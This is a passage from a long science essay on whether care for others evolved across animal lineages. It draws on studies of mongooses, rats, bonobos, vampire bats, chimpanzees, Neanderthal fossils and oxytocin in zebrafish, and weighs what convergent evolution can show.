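Banded mongooses that start fights with other groups seem to be exploiting their own group rather than acting for it, which would count against the idea that care and hostility evolved as a package. These small African carnivores raise their pups cooperatively, and they fight neighbouring groups with unusual ferocity. In *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) analysed 633 contests in Uganda over 21 years. Of the 510 they could classify, 45 per cent went beyond war cries and chasing to physical violence. Where researchers know the cause of death, fights between groups account for at least 10 per cent of adult deaths and 20 per cent of infant deaths.

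Johnstone, Cant and colleagues (2020), in *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal*, found that females start the fights between mongoose groups, though almost all the adults killed are male. Mongooses rarely leave the group they were born in, so a female's potential mates at home are often relatives. Fertile females may lead the group deep into rival territory, with the males that guard them following behind, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The females then mate with rival males during the fight. About 18 per cent of pups have fathers from rival groups, and those pups are heavier and survive better than the rest.

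Johnstone and colleagues added leaders of this kind to a standard model of animal fighting and found that when the individuals that start a fight get most of the benefit and others suffer the harm, severe violence can evolve even though it lowers the population's average reproductive success. Unlike Choi and Bowles's fighters, which take risks that benefit their companions, the female mongooses put their companions at risk. Loyalty may still be part of why the males fight, although they are also guarding mates. Shared infant care and lethal hostility coexist in this species, but the hostility has a separate explanation.

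Ants fight wars, although as far as anyone can tell they don't care about one another. In California, Argentine ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart belong to a single supercolony and mix peacefully, even though most of them are barely related. Where that supercolony meets another, workers from the two sides kill each other in their millions. The ants recognise members of their own supercolony by the waxy scent on their bodies. Neither their tolerance of strangers within the supercolony nor their attacks on outsiders is therefore good evidence of what they feel.

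Conflict with outsiders doesn't reliably make group members friendlier to each other. *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict* compares results from many species. Green wood hoopoes and samango monkeys have more friendly contact within their group after facing rivals, but Javan gibbons have less, and bonnet macaques become more aggressive towards their own group. A common enemy may unite animals that need each other to fight, while others may take their agitation out on whoever is nearest.

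### Which strangers will a rat free?

Rats allow a more direct test of what determines which animals they will help, because experimenters can choose whom they grow up with. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) repeated the trapped-rat experiment with two strains. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawley males, and the trapped rats were either of the same strain or black-and-white Long-Evans rats. Some of the white rats had lived with one Long-Evans rat for two weeks and then with another white rat for a week before they met a trapped Long-Evans stranger. Others had grown up from birth in Long-Evans litters.

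| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only its own strain** | Cagemate, own strain | 6 of 8 |
| **Only its own strain** | Stranger, own strain | 10 of 12 |
| **Only its own strain** | Stranger, other strain | 4 of 16 |
| **Living with a rat of the other strain** | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| **Had lived with a rat of the other strain** | Stranger, other strain | 8 of 12 |
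| **Raised by the other strain** | Stranger, other strain | 5 of 8 |
| **Raised by the other strain** | Stranger, own strain | 1 of 8 |

Genetic similarity made no difference by itself. White rats raised by Long-Evans mothers freed trapped Long-Evans strangers but mostly ignored white ones. The only fostered rat that freed a white stranger was also the only one that had been with another white rat after its eyes opened. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, which may have made them slower to help. But anxiety can't easily explain why they freed one strain more often than the other.

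In nature a rat mostly grows up among relatives, so kin selection could favour helping any familiar kind of rat. Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat were enough to make most white rats free other Long-Evans rats they had never met. Contact widened the range of rats they would help, as Darwin's account of the social instincts would lead us to expect.

Whether contact widened their concern is less clear. Rats that failed to open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out, and those that met an unfamiliar strain showed little interest in it. Rats open the door partly because they want company, so living with a Long-Evans rat may only have made such rats seem safe to be near. A test in which rats could help a soaked rat but not meet it afterwards would help to separate concern from a desire for company. *In search of prosociality in rodents* mentions an experiment in which adult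 rats freed only their own kind, whereas adolescents also freed outsiders. If that result holds, the bias develops with age.

### Bonobos and their neighbours

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they often get on with neighbouring groups. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, followed two groups in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo for two years. The groups met nearly 100 times, sometimes for weeks, and spent a fifth of the study together. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10 per cent of more than 3,700 grooming interactions and 6 per cent of food shares were between members of different groups. Only 14 per cent of the bonobos that shared food with an outsider got any back from that partner during the study.

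The cooperation between groups was selective, since bonobos that cooperated more within their own group tended to pair up with outsiders that did the same. Some of it was also aggressive, since 15 per cent of all alliances against a third bonobo included members of both groups. The food-sharing may reflect tolerance more than an urge to give. Even so, chimpanzees are not known to share food with other groups.

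Bonobos distinguish their own group from others. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (Cheng, Samuni and colleagues, 2025) reports that groupmates joined forces to attack a bonobo more than three times as often per hour when another group was present. About three-quarters of those attacks were on outsiders. But usually only two or three animals took part, most of them females, and males were the main targets. With outsiders present, a male joined only 4 per cent of the joint attacks he could have joined, whereas male chimpanzees at Taï and Ngogo take part in collective defence about 85 per cent of the time. Bonobos' oxytocin levels did not rise when outsiders were present, and in males they fell.

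Hostility to outsiders and aggression within a group vary separately, so animals that are peaceful toward other groups may still fight often among themselves. Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that male bonobos at Kokolopori were aggressive to other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe. The bonobos mostly fought one on one, whereas the chimpanzees more often ganged up, which is more dangerous. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* gives another reason to doubt a simple contrast between peaceful bonobos and violent chimpanzees, because groups within each species differ in how well their members tolerate each other around food.

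At least one encounter between bonobo groups has been lethal, despite the general peace between them. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male attacked Rose, a mother from the neighbouring group, in August 2024. Within 15 minutes, a juvenile from the attackers' group was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male later dragged the infant along the ground and dropped her. Then Chapman, one of the females that had attacked Rose, took the infant, supported her while travelling and held her to the nipple, though Chapman probably had little or no milk. The infant died the next day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

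It was the first recorded infant death of this kind in decades of research on wild bonobos, and the researchers think it was a by-product of the attack rather than its aim. One case can't support much, but the idea of parochial altruism links hostility to outsiders with care limited to one's own group, and Chapman cared for Rose's daughter after attacking Rose, an outsider. Bonobos at another site, Wamba, have successfully adopted two infants from other communities.

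### Competition, care and strangers

Bonobos and Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins both give costly help to unrelated outsiders without an immediate return. Samuni, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins*, suggest that several shared traits made this possible. Both species grow up slowly, have flexible social lives and are good at dealing with others, but chimpanzees are much the same. Bonobos and dolphins differ most clearly from chimpanzees in not defending a range. Two species are too few to prove that this difference is what matters, but it fits other evidence that bonobo groups meet peacefully more often when food is abundant and that chimpanzees kill more where they live at higher densities.

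Hostility is therefore more likely to be a response to competition than a necessary part of how care evolves. Hostility and care can still strengthen each other. Where groups fight over land, selection may favour animals that stand by their companions, and animals that care about their companions have more reason to defend them. This may well have happened in human evolution, as Choi and Bowles propose. But in lion tamarins, prairie voles and mothers of all kinds, care evolved in ways that don't depend on defeating neighbouring groups.

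If animals' care for their group depended on having enemies, peace would eventually undermine it, as happens in Choi and Bowles's simulation, where the peaceful populations contain few altruists. But if hostility comes from competition, reducing the competition should remove a barrier to kindness to strangers without weakening kindness within the group. It would not make animals care about strangers, though, because two groups that have stopped fighting may just ignore each other.

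There is little evidence that even the most tolerant animals are kind to complete strangers. The Kokolopori bonobos met their neighbours so often that many must have known each other well. Captive bonobos do share food with bonobos they have never met, but *Food Sharing across Borders* describes this as partly a way of making contact, so they may share because they want the stranger's company. The rats freed strangers only if they had lived with a rat of the stranger's kind, and Chapman's stranger was an infant, which a mother is already disposed to look after. In both cases the stranger resembled someone the animal would have helped anyway.

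## Who is cared for when they cannot repay?

The hardest test of animal kindness is whether animals go on helping companions that are dying, badly disabled or orphaned. Such companions have much less to offer, so the prospect of a return is a poor explanation for any help they get. By contrast, a vampire bat that feeds a hungry roost-mate may need feeding itself next month, and a raven that sits with a beaten ally may want its support in a later fight.

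Survival alone doesn't show that an animal was helped. A lame chimpanzee that finds its own food may have lived for years only because the others tolerated it. When others do help, they may be relatives. An adult may also respond to an orphan as it would to its own young, which biologists call misdirected parental care. And animals can rarely know which sick companions will recover. If most do, a habit of tending them could benefit the helpers on average, and those that never recover would be tended too.

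### A disabled infant at Mahale

*An observation of a severely disabled infant chimpanzee in the wild* (Matsumoto, Itoh and colleagues, 2016) describes a female born in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains with symptoms resembling Down syndrome. A healthy chimpanzee can sit up by six months, but she couldn't until her 20th month, and the researchers never saw her walk or eat plants. Her feet were too weak to grip her mother's hair, so her mother, Christina, held her up with one hand and walked on her other three limbs. Christina also had to place her on the breast before she could suckle. Christina once gave up fishing for ants in a tree because she needed one arm to hang on and the other to hold the infant. The infant lived for 23 months.

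Christina actively helped her infant with what she couldn't do herself. The only other regular helper was also family: the infant's sister Xantip, who looked after her for 14 per cent of the observed time when the infant was 10 to 11 months old. Unrelated chimpanzees tried to touch the infant, as they do with healthy ones. Christina had been fairly tolerant of such helpers before, but she didn't let them groom or carry this infant. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that she may have understood that the infant was unsafe with others. Because Christina kept them away, we can't tell whether unrelated chimpanzees would have helped.

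Kinship explains less of Christina's care than it seems to, because an infant that will never breed can't pass on its mother's genes. Her extra effort probably brought no evolutionary benefit. Selection presumably favoured mothers that responded to whatever their infants needed, and the response continued even when the infant would never breed. Either concern for the infant or a fixed reaction to helplessness would produce this behaviour, but concern would better explain Christina's adjustments.

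Mothers don't always make this effort. Matsumoto and colleagues mention a captive chimpanzee that neglected an infant with a similar condition, and another that took ten days, with human support, to accept her disabled infant. In a group of Japanese macaques on Awaji Island, where about 16 per cent of infants were born with malformed limbs, mothers may have made up for the disability by carrying their infants for longer.

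### The bat that adopted a stranger's pup

Adoption of an unrelated orphan is a better test. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes the history of one adoption in a captive colony in Panama. Two females, Lilith and BD, came from sites 340 kilometres apart and first met in July 2019. They groomed each other more and more, and BD became Lilith's main food donor. Lilith gave birth in August, fell ill and died 19 days later. By then BD was grooming and feeding the pup and producing milk, although she had shown no sign of pregnancy. She was still nursing it when the study ended seven weeks later.

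BD groomed this pup for 52 seconds an hour and groomed no other juvenile for more than 4 seconds an hour. None of the 20 other adult females helped the pup nearly as much. BD ranked only fifth for grooming and feeding other adults, so she was not exceptionally generous in general.

Razik and colleagues think BD's friendship with Lilith was part of the reason. BD fed Lilith more as Lilith neared death, when a bat that helped only in return for help might have stopped. This is only a small piece of evidence for attachment rather than strict reciprocity, because Lilith had returned BD's grooming almost exactly and was ill for only a few weeks.

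But friendship with the mother can't be necessary. In an earlier captive colony, females adopted newly caught pups whose mothers had died on the way to the laboratory. These females too began to produce milk, though they had never met the pups or their mothers. It seems a motherless pup can set off a parental response in some females, perhaps more easily in captivity. BD had spent almost two years in captivity for a previous study, while Gerald Wilkinson never saw a female nurse another's pup in over 400 hours of watching wild vampire bats.

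Misdirected parenting is therefore a good explanation of why vampire bats sometimes adopt, but it doesn't settle what motivates the adopter. Razik and colleagues point out that people find adopting unrelated children rewarding, whether or not it has any evolutionary benefit. If a mother bat cares about her own pup, an adopter using the same parental responses probably cares about her adopted pup.

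Wild chimpanzees adopt orphans too, and kinship often explains it. Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues (2014), in *‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees*, combined new cases from Uganda's Budongo Forest with published ones from other sites, and drew attention to adoption by older brothers and sisters. But chimpanzees have also adopted unrelated orphans, perhaps ones they already got on with. Interest in infants doesn't always benefit the infants, though. Razik and colleagues note that females of several primate species try to kidnap them from other group members.

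### Wounds and snares

Chimpanzees sometimes treat one another's injuries. In *Self-directed and prosocial wound care, snare removal, and hygiene behaviors*, Freymann, Hobaiter and colleagues (2025) searched three decades of records from two communities in Budongo and found 34 cases of chimpanzees tending themselves and seven of one chimpanzee tending another. In four of these seven cases, the helper treated a wound, for instance by licking it or applying chewed leaves. In two, the helper freed a companion from a hunter's snare, and in one, it helped with hygiene after mating. Four of the seven pairs were not close relatives. At Fongoli in Senegal, an adolescent male carried the infant of an unrelated, injured female for two days until she recovered.

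These records are good evidence that such help happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. They came largely from logbooks of noteworthy events, a video archive and anecdotes that researchers volunteered. People are more likely to write down that a chimpanzee licked a companion's wound than that one walked past it. In eight months of their own fieldwork, Freymann and colleagues documented 12 injuries in one community and five injured chimpanzees in the other, but saw no chimpanzee tend another's wound. Other members of the community had probably inflicted most of these injuries.

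Chimpanzees also rarely free each other from snares, although about 40 per cent of the chimpanzees in one of the communities have been injured by them. *Insect applications to open wounds by chimpanzees in the wild* (Kolff, Acosta Flórez and colleagues, 2025) reports that chimpanzees at Ngogo put insects on their own wounds five times and on a companion's wound once.

Freymann and colleagues take help for unrelated chimpanzees as further evidence of empathy, but *Sickness and Healing and the Evolutionary Foundations of Mind and Minding* calls it contestable whether animals that heal others are aware of the others' plight or concerned about it. Removing a snare is better evidence of empathy than licking a wound, because licking is close to ordinary grooming and snares are too recent a human invention for chimpanzees to have evolved a special response to them. But an adult with a wound or a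 snare will often recover and be a useful companion for years, so these cases test willingness to help non-relatives more than willingness to help those who cannot repay.

### The sick and the dying

There are fewer good records of help for animals that are beyond recovery. Freymann and colleagues list several species that care for sick or injured companions, including lions, elephants and the dwarf mongooses that Anne Rasa described in 1983. They note that such care is most common between close kin. Dwarf mongooses live in family groups and breed cooperatively, so kinship is an obvious explanation for their care. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* discusses dolphins and elephants that held up companions unable to swim or stand. They don't usually do this for healthy companions, so they seem to have understood that these ones could no longer swim or stand. Their behavior is somewhat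 stronger evidence of insight than of concern.

Sickness can also drive companions away. *Responses to dying and dead adult companions* describes a 28-year-old Japanese macaque from her group's highest-ranking family. When she came back from an absence in July 2007, she groomed all four of her daughters within two hours. In August she was wounded, probably by an unknown male, and disappeared again. When she returned, dying and infested with maggots, her companions reacted with aversion, even though the group included her daughters and two of her sisters.

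Avoiding or attacking the sick can protect the healthy. *Why Care* contrasts animals that feed or guard sick companions with those that harm them to the community's benefit, such as termites, which cannibalise their sick. An animal that shuns a sick companion may still have felt affection for it, just as a person may love a relative and recoil from their infected wound. But such aversion suggests that disgust or fear often overrides concern in animals.

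### Fossils of people who survived

No one can observe how early humans behaved, but their bones can show that someone lived for years with a serious impairment. The table lists six individuals whose survival researchers have attributed to help from others.

| Individual | When they lived | Age at death | Impairment | Help inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dmanisi skull, Georgia** | 1.77 million years ago | Adult | Only one tooth left, most of the others lost long before death | Soft food, perhaps from others |
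| **Cranium 14, Sima de los Huesos, Spain** | About 430,000 years ago | 5 to 12 | Deformed skull and face, possible brain damage | Extra care during childhood |
| **La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1, France** | 50,000 to 60,000 years ago | 25 to 40 | Severe tooth loss, arthritis, diseased left hip | Suitable food, nursing, help when the group moved |
| **Shanidar 1, Iraq** | About 50,000 years ago | 40 to 50 | Crushed eye socket, right forearm missing, limp, deafness | Food and protection |
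| **La Ferrassie 1, France** | 43,000 to 45,000 years ago | 40 to 55 | Healed break at the top of the thigh bone, later a long final illness | Up to three months' support, later all his food |
| **Cova Negra child, Spain** | Unknown | At least 6 | Hearing loss, vertigo, probable Down syndrome | Years of care, from more than the mother |

A skeleton is evidence of compassion only if the person needed help to survive and those who helped did so because they cared. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

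### Did they need help?

Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils* describes David DeGusta's objection to the claim that a nearly toothless Neanderthal jaw from the Bau de l'Aubesier in France shows that companions kept its owner alive. DeGusta looked through reports on wild monkeys and apes and found animals with as much tooth loss and bone disease as the Neanderthal, or more. Nobody argues that companions kept these animals alive, so the jaw alone is not good evidence of care. Matsumoto and colleagues cite an even more striking survivor, a healthy baboon in Uganda with no upper jaw or nose.

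Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, accept part of this argument. Wild apes manage with one eye, or after losing a hand or foot in a snare, so Shanidar 1's damaged eye and missing forearm would not by themselves prove that he had help. But they reply that comparing tooth loss alone is not enough, because the Aubesier and Dmanisi individuals also had badly infected or inflamed jaws. This is a fair reply but not a conclusive one, since the researchers who described the Dmanisi skull in 2005 allowed that its owner might have lived on soft plants and animal food without anyone's help.

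The case that Shanidar 1 was cared for rests on his combination of impairments. Bony growths had blocked his right ear canal and most of the left one, so he was effectively deaf in his right ear and probably heard poorly in his left. (Trinkaus and Villotte relied on a 1970s examination of the skull in Baghdad, without X-rays.) With one arm, a limp and poor hearing, he would have been very vulnerable to predators if he were alone. He must at least have lived among people who tolerated him and let him share the safety of the group, and they very probably shared food with him too. It is harder to say whether anyone nursed him.

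Cranium 14 is weaker evidence of active help. One of the seams in this child's skull had closed too early, which deformed the head and may have raised the pressure on the brain. Ana Gracia and colleagues described the skull in 2009. They thought the child might have needed extra care, and concluded that it had received the same attention as other children despite the deformity. That would show acceptance, but every human child needs years of attention, and nobody knows how much the condition affected this child's abilities.

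### The Cova Negra child

The Cova Negra child may have needed much more care. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes scans of a bone fragment containing the child's inner ear. One of the canals that control balance was abnormally wide, a nearby duct was about seven times its normal width, and the cochlea, which converts sound into nerve signals, was small. In living people, such defects cause severe hearing loss and attacks of disabling vertigo. The team considered six syndromes that can cause some of these defects, and only Down syndrome matched all of them.

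Children with Down syndrome often have weak muscles, suckle poorly and walk late. Conde-Valverde and colleagues mention five prehistoric children with the condition, none of whom lived past 16 months. The Neanderthal child they studied lived to at least six. They argue that a Neanderthal mother who was often on the move could hardly have provided the necessary care alone, so others must have looked after the child or taken over some of her work.

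The argument that the Cova Negra child received intensive care depends heavily on the diagnosis of Down syndrome, because other people with badly formed inner ears grew up, with or without help. Martin, Velemínský and colleagues (2026), in *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens*, found 13 people, mostly from the Nile Valley and all from the past 10,000 years, whose inner ears were shaped much like the child's. Many had the same widened duct. Eleven of the 13 were adults, their fragmentary skeletons showed no other abnormalities, and the researchers could not identify a particular syndrome. Martin and colleagues do not dispute the child's diagnosis, and it may well be right. The clearest signs of Down syndrome in the child were the swollen balance canal and the small chamber beside it, and the Nile Valley group generally had neither.

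It is also slightly uncertain whether the child was a Neanderthal. The fragment came from a disturbed, undated layer that contained some later artefacts, so Conde-Valverde and colleagues identified it by the shape of the ear, with a probability of 94 per cent. But the malformed *Homo sapiens* ears in Martin's sample also looked more like Neanderthal ears than normal ones did. Other features of the child's ear, such as the number of turns in the cochlea, support the original identification.

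Conde-Valverde and colleagues compare the child with the Mahale chimpanzee and say it died because Christina couldn't cope after Xantip stopped helping. Xantip did stop helping when she had an infant of her own, about a month before her sister died, but Matsumoto and colleagues, who wrote the original report, don't know what caused the death.

A child's inability to repay doesn't rule out reciprocity. Anyone who helped could have been a relative or a friend of the mother, and the mother was able to return the favour. The child is better evidence that Neanderthals shared childcare than that they helped without any prospect of a return.

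### Did the helpers care?

Lorna Tilley developed a step-by-step method for inferring care from skeletons. The researcher diagnoses the condition, then uses modern medical knowledge to work out what the person could no longer do in the way of life of the time. The next step is to infer what help the person needed to survive. This might be direct support, such as feeding and nursing, or accommodation, such as giving the person lighter work or waiting for them when the group moved. Finally, the researcher considers what the help implies about the group.

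The method works best when a person clearly needed care. *Prehistoric People Cared for the Sick and Disabled* (Archaeology, 2012) reports that Tilley and Marc Oxenham studied the remains of a person who lived in northern Vietnam 4,000 years ago. The person had fused vertebrae and weak bones, and probably became paralysed from the waist down. Someone in that condition could not have lived long without help. At the time of the report, researchers knew of about 30 such cases worldwide.

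*Calculated or caring?* (Spikins, Needham and colleagues, 2018), which Tilley co-wrote, uses her analyses of the two French Neanderthals to argue that Neanderthal care was compassionate. In his last months, the man from La Ferrassie had an illness that probably began in his heart or lungs and would have left him unable to hunt or forage. His companions must have seen enough sickness to realise that he would not recover, so they can't have been feeding him in the hope of getting a hunter back. The man from La Chapelle is a less clear case because, although he couldn't hunt, Spikins and colleagues think he could still have prepared food, made tools or minded children, which would have been a kind of repayment.

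Parts of this reconstruction go well beyond what the bones show. Spikins and colleagues list massage, fever management and help with hygiene among the care that La Ferrassie 1 would have needed during his worst episodes. A diagnosis can show that such care would have helped him, but he could have survived for months on food and water alone.

Katherine Dettwyler argued in 1991 that researchers who see compassion in such skeletons rely on unwarranted assumptions. Her criticism is strongest on motive. People feed disabled relatives out of love, duty, fear of criticism or respect for the person's past standing, and a healed bone looks the same in every case. Spikins and colleagues answer that archaeologists demand more proof of compassion for Neanderthals than for later people. They are probably right about the double standard, but it could equally be a reason to be more sceptical about the later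 skeletons.

Some evidence also suggests that Neanderthals left people behind. Erik Trinkaus, who has long argued that Shanidar 1 had support, noticed that few Neanderthals had disabling leg injuries when they died. He inferred that groups often abandoned older members who could no longer keep up. Both claims could be true if companions shared food with anyone who could walk. But people with badly broken legs might instead have died where they fell, far from the caves where most skeletons survive. And the man from La Ferrassie recovered from a break at the top of his thigh bone, which would have kept him from moving far for several weeks.

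Fossils, like field anecdotes, are a biased sample. An injured person whose companions nursed them for years leaves a skeleton with healed injuries, while one who was abandoned leaves a skeleton with a fresh injury or is never found. The known cases can therefore show that some early humans helped disabled people, but not how many they failed to help.

Natural selection could easily have favoured caring for the injured. Few Neanderthals reached adulthood without a significant injury, so in a group that looked after its injured, many would have recovered, and almost everyone would have needed the same help at some time. People who cared about their companions would have helped them without estimating their chances of recovery, even when a man was obviously dying.

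## What can be inferred from care appearing in many lineages?

Neanderthals fed a dying man, a vampire bat nursed her dead companion's pup, and ravens sit with companions that have lost fights. If animals this different all seem to care about one another, that could be evidence that evolution generally tends to produce kindness. Biologists reason this way about other traits. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, evolved flippers separately, which suggests that flippers are useful to large animals that swim. For kindness, the argument depends on how many times care evolved separately, and on whether the lineages that evolved it had anything in common besides repeated interactions among their members.

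### When repetition points to a law

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought that small early differences would send evolution down a very different path, and that humans would probably not reappear in a thousand replays. His fellow palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris answered with a long list of similar traits that had evolved independently. Insects and spiders, for example, have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times. He argued that if evolution keeps producing the same results, a replay should produce them too.

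Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, reply that we can infer very little from the number of repetitions alone. Ant mimics can evolve only where there are ants. If ants exist only because of an unlikely event in the distant past, most replays of evolution would produce neither ants nor their mimics. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but they depend on beetles in the same way. Vessels for carrying water have evolved much less often, yet they are better evidence of a general law, because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

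Powell and Mariscal judge a convergence by how specific the shared trait is, how independently the lineages evolved it, and how common the necessary conditions are. Much of the evidence about animal helping is weak by the first criterion. "Helping" is broad enough to describe what bacteria, ants and people all do for one another, so we can infer little about care from its repeated evolution. Comforting a companion after a fight is a more specific trait, so finding it in both ravens and chimpanzees is more informative.

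The two views of kindness disagree mainly about the conditions under which care evolves. On the repeated-interaction view, repeated interaction favors care in any social animal, much as fast swimming favors a streamlined body in any large animal. On the evolutionary-conditions view, care may evolve many times, but only where relatives or dependent young make it worthwhile.

In *Convergence as Evidence*, Currie (2013) describes the reasoning as taking a trait and its environment from one lineage and projecting the pair on to another. If ravens in lasting groups console each other, we might expect another animal that lives in lasting groups to do the same. The projection fails if the ravens' behaviour depended on something the other animal lacks.

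In *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, Currie points out that marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times but never, as far as anyone knows, a cat-like one. Cats kill by clamping their jaws on the throat, and a gap between their teeth leaves room for the windpipe. Marsupials may be unable to evolve this gap because their molars all emerge from a single point on each side of the jaw. Or their skulls may have little freedom to change because newborns need a strong jaw very early, for the climb to the pouch. Hunting can favor cat-like jaws only in lineages that are able to evolve them, and social life could likewise favor care only in lineages that are able to evolve it.

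### Why related species are not separate evidence

Suppose the common ancestor of ten monkey species consoled its companions. All ten species may console today because they inherited the habit, in which case ten studies would be evidence of a single evolutionary event. The monkeys may also have inherited group living and slow-growing infants from the same ancestor. Care would then appear alongside both traits in every species, even if only one of those traits had contributed to the evolution of care.

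Close relatives that evolve a trait separately are still not fully independent cases, because they start with similar bodies and brains. Anolis lizards on different Caribbean islands evolved similar forms to suit similar habitats. Some researchers have treated the islands as replays of evolution, although the lizards all began with nearly the same pattern of development. Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases in which selection keeps reusing inherited developmental processes that could easily have been different. Gould's view predicts such repetitions, so they are not evidence against it.

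Convergence is weaker evidence when the species are closely related, and *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) notes that the classic examples often are. In a study of 212 species of stick and leaf insects, Boisseau (2025) found that lineages ended up more alike when their habitats were more alike, but that the time since they had separated also mattered. Prairie voles and mice are both rodents, so consolation in one and helpful grooming in the other are weaker evidence of a general law than consolation in a rodent and a bird.

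### Did birds and mammals inherit care?

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, so comparing the two groups is the best available test of whether care evolved independently. Parental care, the likely starting point on the evolutionary-conditions view, probably evolved separately in each. *The Parental Dilemma* says it evolved independently in many groups of animals. It is essential in most birds but rare in many other groups of vertebrates, according to *Neurotranscriptomic changes associated with chick-directed parental care in adult non-reproductive Japanese quail*. If the common ancestor cared for its young, many of its descendant lineages must have lost the behavior.

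However, a behaviour can evolve separately in two lineages and still rely on the same inherited mechanisms. *Prospects for sociogenomics in avian cooperative breeding and parental care* lists the preoptic area among the brain regions important for parental behaviour in birds. The cells that mice need both for tending pups and for comforting adults are in the same area. Even fish seem to use some of the same mechanisms. *Neurogenomic insights into paternal care and its relation to territorial aggression* compared genes involved in care in stickleback fathers and mouse mothers, and found more overlap than expected by chance. Work on poison frogs and cichlid fish also points to shared principles across vertebrates, according to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*.

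Two lineages can evolve a trait separately even if they share some of the genes behind it. The gene Pax-6 triggers eye development in both vertebrates and arthropods, the group that includes insects. Powell and Mariscal still count the complex eyes of the two groups as having evolved separately, because Pax-6 does not determine how the lens and retina are arranged. For care, the equivalent question is whether the inherited mechanisms make an animal respond to another's need or only switch on whatever social behaviour the species has.

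### Oxytocin and frightened fish

Oxytocin is the best-studied candidate for such machinery. Theofanopoulou, Gedman and colleagues (2021), in *Universal nomenclature for oxytocin–vasotocin ligand and receptor families*, analysed the genomes of 35 vertebrate species. They concluded that the oxytocin gene arose near the origin of vertebrates as a copy of the gene for vasotocin, a related hormone whose mammalian form is vasopressin. Biochemists had called the bird version of oxytocin mesotocin and the fish version isotocin, but the gene is the same. The receptors descend from a single receptor in an ancestor that vertebrates shared with invertebrates. Liutkeviciute, Koehbach and colleagues (2016), in *Global map of oxytocin/vasopressin-like neuropeptide signalling in insects*, put the origin of the signalling system at about 600 million years ago.

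Having these hormones is a poor guide to whether an animal cares about others. *An oxytocin/vasopressin-related neuropeptide modulates social foraging behavior in the clonal raider ant* notes that animals from jellyfish to humans have some version of them. In mammals they also regulate milk release, blood pressure and water balance. Honeybee colonies are among the most cooperative in nature, yet *Comparative and Evolutionary Physiology of Vasopressin/ Oxytocin-Type Neuropeptide Signaling in Invertebrates* reports that honeybees have lost the system altogether.

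Prairie voles can form bonds without the oxytocin receptor. Experiments with drugs that block the receptor had suggested that it was critical, but *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) reported that voles bred without it still preferred their mates to strangers. Perhaps their brains compensated during development, whereas a drug given to an adult leaves no time for that.

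*Oxytocin regulation of social transmission of fear in zebrafish* (Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues, 2023) examines whether fish and mammals inherited the ability to catch fear from their own kind from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. An injured zebrafish releases a substance from its skin that makes other zebrafish dart about and then freeze. The researchers added this substance, or plain water, to a tank holding a small shoal. Another fish watched from a neighbouring tank, where it could see the shoal but not smell the substance.

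Ordinary fish froze more when they watched a shoal in distress. Fish without a working gene for oxytocin, or for either of its two receptors, showed no clear increase. An injection of oxytocin restored the response in fish that could not make the hormone. The response also involved two brain regions that seem to correspond to the lateral septum and striatum of mammals, which are involved in the spread of fear from one rodent to another.

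In a second experiment, each watcher saw two videos of the same fish, one of it swimming calmly and one of it repeatedly taking fright. Both screens then showed the fish swimming calmly, and the watcher could approach either. Ordinary zebrafish preferred the screen where they had seen the fish in distress, while the mutants preferred the other one. The supplement to the published version, *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* (2023), states that in both experiments the watchers had never met the fish they saw.

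Fish and mammals probably inherited some of this response from a common ancestor more than 400 million years ago. Alternatively, oxytocin may already have regulated social behaviour in early vertebrates, and fear contagion that depends on it may have evolved more than once. The matching brain regions favour the first explanation but are not decisive, because they, like oxytocin, are involved in many kinds of social behaviour.

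It is less clear that the fish were showing concern. Akinrinade and colleagues suggest that approaching a distressed fish may be prosocial, because company calms frightened zebrafish, but they say this needs more evidence. Reddon and Swaney, in *Fellowship of the fin*, offer the simpler explanation that a frightened fish may know about a nearby predator, which makes it a useful companion. They suggest that oxytocin acts as a "social spotlight" that makes information from others count for more. The biologist Hans Hofmann likewise told the Associated Press (2023) that oxytocin is more like a thermostat for what matters socially than a "love" hormone.

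The mutants turned towards the distressed fish as much as ordinary fish did, which complicates the spotlight explanation. They may have looked at it but given little weight to what they saw. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, a study of zebrafish larvae, also concludes that oxytocin signalling in this species may not necessarily be prosocial.

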